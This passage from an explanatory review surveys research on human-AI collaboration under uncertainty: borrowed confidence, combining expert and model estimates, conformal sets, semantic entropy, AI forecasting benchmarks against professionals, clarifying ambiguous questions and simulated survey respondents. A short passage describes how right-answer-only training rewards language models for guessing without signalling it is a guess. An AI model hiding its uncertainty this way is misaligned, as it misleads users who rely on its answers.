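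Such results are not unusual. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

### Borrowed confidence

Precision weighting requires the expert to know both her own reliability and the model's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that working with a model can change people's confidence without changing their ability. They asked 270 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant judged 40 cases alone, 40 with a model, and 40 alone again, and stated a confidence for every answer. The model's accuracy and average confidence were both 80%.

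While people worked with the model, their average confidence moved towards the model's 80%, and after the model was gone it stayed closer to 80% than it had been at the start. Their own accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout, so someone whose confidence rose towards 80% became less calibrated. The effect was the same whether the model advised participants, shared the decision with them or decided while they watched. The shift was smaller when people learned the correct answer after each case, and it was no longer statistically detectable once they were working alone.

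Every participant worked with the model in the middle stage, so the experiment can't rule out that some of the change came from practice. If the effect is real, it undermines the weighting that uncertainty is meant to support. Suppose the specialist's errors have a standard deviation of 20 days and the model's have one of 10. The best combination of her estimate of 80 days and its estimate of 60 is then 64. If her confidence comes to match the model's and she weights the two equally, she will say 70, and her typical error will be 11.2 days, compared with 8.9 for the best combination and 10 if she had copied the model.

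*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) used the same tendency to teach people better judgement. In the study, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in photos were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the answers, then judged 100 more and saw a model's prediction after each one. Finally, they judged 180 cells without feedback or help.

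All the participants saw predictions from the same model, which was right for about 94% of the cells, but three groups saw its certainty displayed differently. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy because it had learned from people's probability judgements. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were above 90% or below 10% for more than four-fifths of the cells. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

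At first, all three groups were far too certain. When they were later tested alone, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated. Its calibration error, the reliability part of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors barely changed. When this group gave a probability of 90%, the event happened roughly 65% of the time before they saw the model and about 77% of the time afterwards.

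The cautious group had become less certain overall but had not learned which cells were hard to judge. Its advantage disappeared once the researchers corrected everyone's probabilities for general overconfidence, and all three groups became slightly more accurate by about the same amount. The well-calibrated display probably didn't help because it showed novices who were right 70% of the time the certainty of a model that was right 94% of the time.

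The result concerns what people learned from the model, not how well they decided while using it, and it may not hold for trained experts or last beyond a single session. The paper also cites earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions with a model's help when its displayed confidence was more extreme. The best display for making an immediate decision may therefore differ from the best display for training. The paper argues that users should still have access to the calibrated probabilities, and that any version adjusted for teaching should be clearly labeled as adjusted.

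### When nobody knows how good the model is

The specialist in the first example knew the standard deviation of the model's errors. Often nobody knows it, because the model or its use is new. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when a person without this information can be sure of gaining from a model. Their example is a scientist who can easily ask a language model to forecast the results of many experiments, but can check a forecast only by running the experiment.

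In the basic setup, the truth, the expert's estimate and the model's estimate are normally distributed. The expert knows how her estimates relate to the truth and to the model's estimates, but she doesn't know how closely the model's estimates follow the truth. She wants a rule for combining the two estimates that, for every level of model quality she considers possible, does better than ignoring the model.

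If she knew the model's quality, almost any new information in its estimates would help. Without that knowledge, the answer depends on whether she and the model tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent or negatively correlated, and she can assume some minimum link between the model's estimates and the truth, a rule with a guaranteed gain exists. If their errors are positively correlated, it exists only when

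γ < δ (1 − R²)

γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest covariance between the model's estimates and the truth, and R² is the share of the outcome's variance that her own estimates explain. The more of that variance her estimates explain, the less shared error she can tolerate.

When a model's quality is uncertain, the people who know least can count on the largest gains from it. Suppose an expert is sure only that the model's estimates have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the truth. If her own estimates explain 75% of the variance, she is sure to gain only if her errors and those of the worst model she considers possible have a correlation below 0.33. If she explains 50%, the limit is 0.58. If she explains only 20%, she is less accurate than even that model, and she gains whatever the correlation. Even with uncorrelated errors,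 the expert who explains 75% is guaranteed only a 6% cut in her average squared error, while the one who explains 20% is guaranteed a 20% cut.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation on real forecasts, using the language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between the people's errors and the model's was 0.96 on a benchmark of questions about future events, with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.22 on the results of 43 survey experiments in social science. Adding the model's forecasts to the people's left the average squared error unchanged on future events and cut it by about 3% on the survey experiments.

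Byun and Wilder also asked the models to reason differently from people, for example by arguing against the obvious answer. This often lowered the correlation, but the correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks. In that case, on the survey experiments, the reduction in error grew to about 6%. They suggest training models to supply what people lack, rather than relying on instructions. Newer models may make different mistakes from those tested, but a more accurate model won't necessarily share fewer mistakes with its users.

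Calibration doesn't show whether a model's errors overlap with an expert's. A forecaster can check calibration by comparing the model's probabilities with outcomes, without consulting any experts. Measuring the overlap requires recording the model's and the expert's predictions on the same cases and comparing both with the outcomes once they are known.

### Letting an algorithm combine the opinions

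If people are poor at weighing a model's judgment against their own, an algorithm could do it for them. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a method in which the expert first lists the answers she considers plausible. An algorithm then removes some and adds others. The method guarantees that the algorithm will rarely remove the true answer if she listed it, and will usually add it if she didn't. The user sets both rates.

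They prove that the best algorithm of this kind needs only two cutoffs on the model's probabilities, a low one for answers on the expert's list and a high one for all others. Suppose a doctor looks at a photo of a skin problem and lists psoriasis and eczema. The model gives melanoma 55%, psoriasis 25%, eczema 12% and a harmless mole 8%. If the cutoffs are 15% and 40%, the algorithm keeps psoriasis, drops eczema and adds melanoma. The doctor's opinion affects the result, because psoriasis would have needed 40% to be included if the doctor had not listed it.

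The method sets its cutoffs using the same steps as ordinary conformal prediction, but applies them separately to past cases in which the expert's list contained the true answer and past cases in which it didn't. As with ordinary conformal sets, new cases have to resemble past ones, and they may stop doing so as experts get used to the system. For example, a doctor who learns that it reliably adds melanoma might stop listing melanoma herself. A second version therefore adjusts the cutoffs after each outcome. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis from text and numerical prediction, with suitable settings, the combined sets had higher coverage than either the expert's or the model's sets alone, smaller size, or both.

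The method needs a record of experts' lists and the true answers, including enough cases in which the list omitted the true answer. If doctors' lists contain the true diagnosis 95% of the time, 1,000 past patients provide only 50 cases for setting the cutoff for additions. The method also returns a set of answers, so the doctor in the example still has to choose between melanoma and psoriasis.

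## Do language models convey the uncertainty in their answers?

In the experiments where people saw probabilities or prediction sets, the experimenters had to add those displays to the model. A language model already computes a probability for every word it writes, but a chatbot normally shows the user only one fluent answer. Showing the probabilities would not be enough, because they describe how likely each word is to come next, and the user wants to know whether the answer is right.

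### Word probabilities and the chance of being right

A language model takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and a model answers, "The old stone bridge in the town opened in 1931." The model gave each of the first nine words a probability of 0.99 and "1931" a probability of 0.3, with the remaining 0.7 spread over other years. The geometric average per word is 0.88, which is misleadingly high because only the last word answers the question.

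A model can also give a sentence a low probability without being uncertain about the answer. If a user asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, a model might be equally likely to produce any of ten sentences, all naming George Eliot. Each sentence has a probability of only 0.1, but the probability that the model names Eliot is 1.

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains for some arithmetic problem end in 42 and 40% end in 48. Once a chain has worked its way to 48, the model gives "48" a probability close to 1 as the final answer. The probability that it answers a to question x is a sum over all the chains r it might have written:

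p(a|x) = Σ p(r|x) p(a|x, r)

A user who sees one chain and its near-certain last step learns nothing about the other chains.

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measured uncertainty about the next token and about the final answer at every step of the reasoning chains of five small models solving school maths problems and logic puzzles. In the maths chains, uncertainty fell as the chain went on, and more steeply when the answer was right. They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was correct from the level and slope of the chain's uncertainty. Its AUROC on the maths problems reached 0.807, and was almost the same when the classifier used only the first 300 tokens. On the logic puzzles, the AUROC ranged from 0.52, hardly better than chance, to 0.80, depending on the model.

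Uncertainty about the next token predicted errors slightly better than uncertainty about the answer. The token probabilities therefore contain information about mistakes, but extracting it required a separate classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong.

### Asking the same question many times

Semantic entropy, a method that became well known in 2024, estimates p(a|x) by sampling several answers to the same question. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, usually by checking whether each implies the other, and the method computes the entropy of the groups' shares. Ten differently worded sentences that all name George Eliot have a semantic entropy of 0, although the entropy of the exact wordings is 3.3 bits. If six of ten answers about the bridge give 1931, three give 1932 and one gives 1928, the semantic entropy is 1.3 bits.

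Ten samples take ten times as much computation as one, and about a third of the time they will still miss an answer that the model gives with 10% probability. A bigger problem is that a model can make the same mistake every time. If most of its training texts give the wrong year for the bridge, all ten answers may give that year, and the semantic entropy will then be 0.

Developers also use repeated runs to improve the answer. In 2025 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, surveyed 19 people who had built prize-winning forecasting bots. Bots that combined several forecasts per question scored about 1,800 points more than those that did not, in a tournament whose winner scored about 6,300 points. The sample is small, and developers who combined forecasts may have done other things better too.

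### Stated confidence and how to train it

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The model predicts this number as it would any other text, so the number will match the model's accuracy only if training has linked the two.

Ordinary training can discourage language models from conveying uncertainty. Grünefeld and colleagues note that the training of reasoning models explicitly rewards only a correct final answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a model does best by guessing even when it has a 5% chance of being right, and it earns no extra points for indicating that the answer is a guess.

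A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, removes this incentive if training applies it to the model's stated chance of being right. For the bridge, where that chance is 30%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.57 for stating 90%.

Several developers have trained models on forecasting questions with known outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses and about 80 outside sources, describes one such model, Foresight-32B, an open model from the company Lightning Rod. On held-out Metaculus questions, its Brier score was 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.211 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that was only prompted. The company Mantic raised another open model's score on past questions from 38.6 to 45.8, matching Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These gains reflect both better calibration and a better ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.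 A model that has learned to give sound probabilities for elections may not do so for factual questions, such as when a bridge was built.

### Forecasts of future events

Forecasting is a good test of stated confidence because the model must give a probability, which can later be checked against the outcome. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 settled yes/no questions from Polymarket, a betting market. The models received only the question and could not search for news. On questions settled after mid-2025, always stating the overall frequency of "yes" gave a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, or 11% to 15% better. A small open model, Qwen 7B, scored 0.234, worse than the constant forecast. Some of the Claude models had training data from after mid-2025, which could only have helped them.

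The models also tended to make large errors on the same questions, with the correlation between two models' squared errors averaging 0.62 across pairs for these later questions. Agreement between several models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent, and the same is true of agreement between ten samples from one model.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event and then applies a statistical correction. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system's Brier score in a live test was 3.6 times worse without search. Much of the uncertainty in the question-only test therefore came from missing inputs, which further training on old text would not have supplied.

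Metaculus has run the most direct comparison with people. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions without the professionals' forecasts being visible to the bots. Each team's forecast combined those of its members, usually by taking the median. The score for a yes/no question that resolved "yes" is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

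so a negative average means that the bots gave less probability to what happened. The last column of the table converts each season's average into a probability, for an event to which the professionals gave 60%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability when the professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
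| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. In spring the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been somewhat worse than the professionals or slightly better. The result depended heavily on which bots were selected, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. People still took the top four individual places in summer.

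These scores reward both calibration and sharpness, so two teams with equal scores may not be equally well calibrated. The best evidence on the bots' calibration comes from the first half of 2025, when they trailed the professionals by the widest margin. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that logistic recalibration of the bots' forecasts from that period improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions. If the corrected probabilities were calibrated, the original ones were typically off by the square root of 0.016, or about 13 percentage points. The 2026 teams may be better calibrated.

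Recalibration can correct either overconfidence or underconfidence, so the gain does not show whether the bots were too confident or too cautious. Other evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues describe the Claude models' forecasts as hedged, but they also cite *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which found leading models systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, another betting market. Developers of the spring 2026 bots disagreed about whether to push forecasts towards 0 and 1 after the model had made them.

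Many developers set a minimum and a maximum on their bots' forecasts. Suppose a professional gives an event a 10% chance and a bot gives it 1%. The bot gains about 10 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 230 if it does. With a floor of 5%, it would gain about 5 points or lose 69. A floor limits the loss when a bot misreads a question, but it makes the forecast useless to an orchard owner who should act on a 3% chance and not on a 1% chance. One developer in the 2025 survey reported a similar loss of detail because the models mostly ignored requests for 1% precision and forecast in steps of 5% or 10%.

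Language models did better on another benchmark. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. One system ranked above them on questions drawn from betting markets and forecasting platforms. However, the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with new systems.

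Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that a model that follows market prices will move with the market even when it overreacts. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026. The Metaculus comparison deserves more weight than ForecastBench because both teams forecast the same questions at about the same time. Still, 99 questions are too few to settle which team is better.

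The leading forecasting systems are mostly specialised ones that run searches and combine many forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts ordinary chat models about six months behind them. Even a good forecasting model states its uncertainty only if instructed to. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots requires a scenario for each outcome and a final probability. A chatbot user who asks whether something will happen may get neither.

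### Questions with more than one right answer

Some uncertainty comes from the question. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" The film had its premiere in London on 4 November 2001, reached British and American cinemas on 16 November and opened in France on 5 December. If t stands for what the user means, the distribution of right answers is

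p(y|x) = Σ p(y|t) p(t|x)

Suppose 70% of the people who type this question want the British or American date, 20% want the premiere and 10% want the French date. A model that has learned every release date can give at most 70% of them the date they want if it answers with a single date, and the intended date has an entropy of 1.16 bits. More training on film history can't reduce this uncertainty, but asking which date the user means can remove it.

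Kirchhof and colleagues argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are poor labels for uncertainty in a conversation. When a question is ambiguous, the uncertainty is irreducible given what the user has typed so far, but the model can reduce it by asking a clarifying question. An earlier study found such ambiguity in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

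Semantic entropy cannot distinguish an ambiguous question from a fact that the model has not learned. Suppose a model is unsure of a single release date and gives three dates with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. It scores 1.16 bits, the same as a model that has learned the correct dates but divides its answers in those proportions among three meanings of the question. Once the user clarifies the question, the second model's answers agree, while the first model's remain scattered.

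One proposal is that an agent should first detect what the user has left out, then ask about it if the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user, and finally explain whatever uncertainty remains. For example, if a wrong date means a loss of 10 for the user, answering a question means a loss of 1, and a guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, then guessing has an expected loss of 3 and asking has a loss of 1. If the user can't answer, asking only adds to the loss. An agent that asks too much will also lose the user's interest, and one that learned from past conversations may ask for something the user has already told it.

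Kirchhof and colleagues want the agent to name the competing possibilities in its final answer, say why it is uncertain between them and suggest what would settle the matter. For the film, that could be one sentence with the British and French dates. They compare this to a conformal set, since the answer should cover the likely possibilities while mentioning as few as it can. The list has to reflect the model's own probabilities, because a model could otherwise recite the doubts people usually express about such questions. They accept that a calibrated number is better for another program, which can compare it with a threshold.

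Kirchhof and colleagues cite an old test in which GPT-3.5 recognised ambiguous questions 57% of the time, when guessing would have achieved 50%, and human raters found only 53% of the follow-up questions helpful. Current models are far more capable, so those figures are weak evidence about them. Even a very capable model still needs to ask for clarification, because only the user has the missing information.

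### Simulated survey respondents

Sometimes the user wants to know how much answers vary. For example, an analyst may describe many imaginary people to a language model and have it answer a survey as each of them, which is much cheaper than interviewing real people. This method can produce a realistic average and still misrepresent how much people differ.

Suppose 60% of city residents and 45% of rural residents support a tax, and the two groups are the same size. If the model knows only where each person lives and always gives the most probable answer, every simulated city resident supports the tax and every rural one opposes it. Total support is 50%, close to the true 52.5%, but the gap between the groups is 100 percentage points instead of 15, and everyone within a group agrees. Sampling each answer from the model's probabilities would restore the disagreement within groups, if those probabilities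 match the shares in the real population.

Too little variation in simulated answers also leads analysts to plan studies that are too small. Suppose that answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.1 among real people and 0.45 in the simulation, with the same average. An analyst who wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two groups needs about 470 real people in each. If she relied on the simulated standard deviation, she would recruit about 80 per group, and her chance of detecting the difference would be about 20%.

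Simulating more people does not help, because it measures the model's average more precisely without showing how far that average is from real people's. She can check for that error by running the simulation on questions that a real sample has already answered. She should compare the standard deviations, the shares of extreme answers and the gaps between groups, because comparing only the averages would not reveal any of the problems in these examples.
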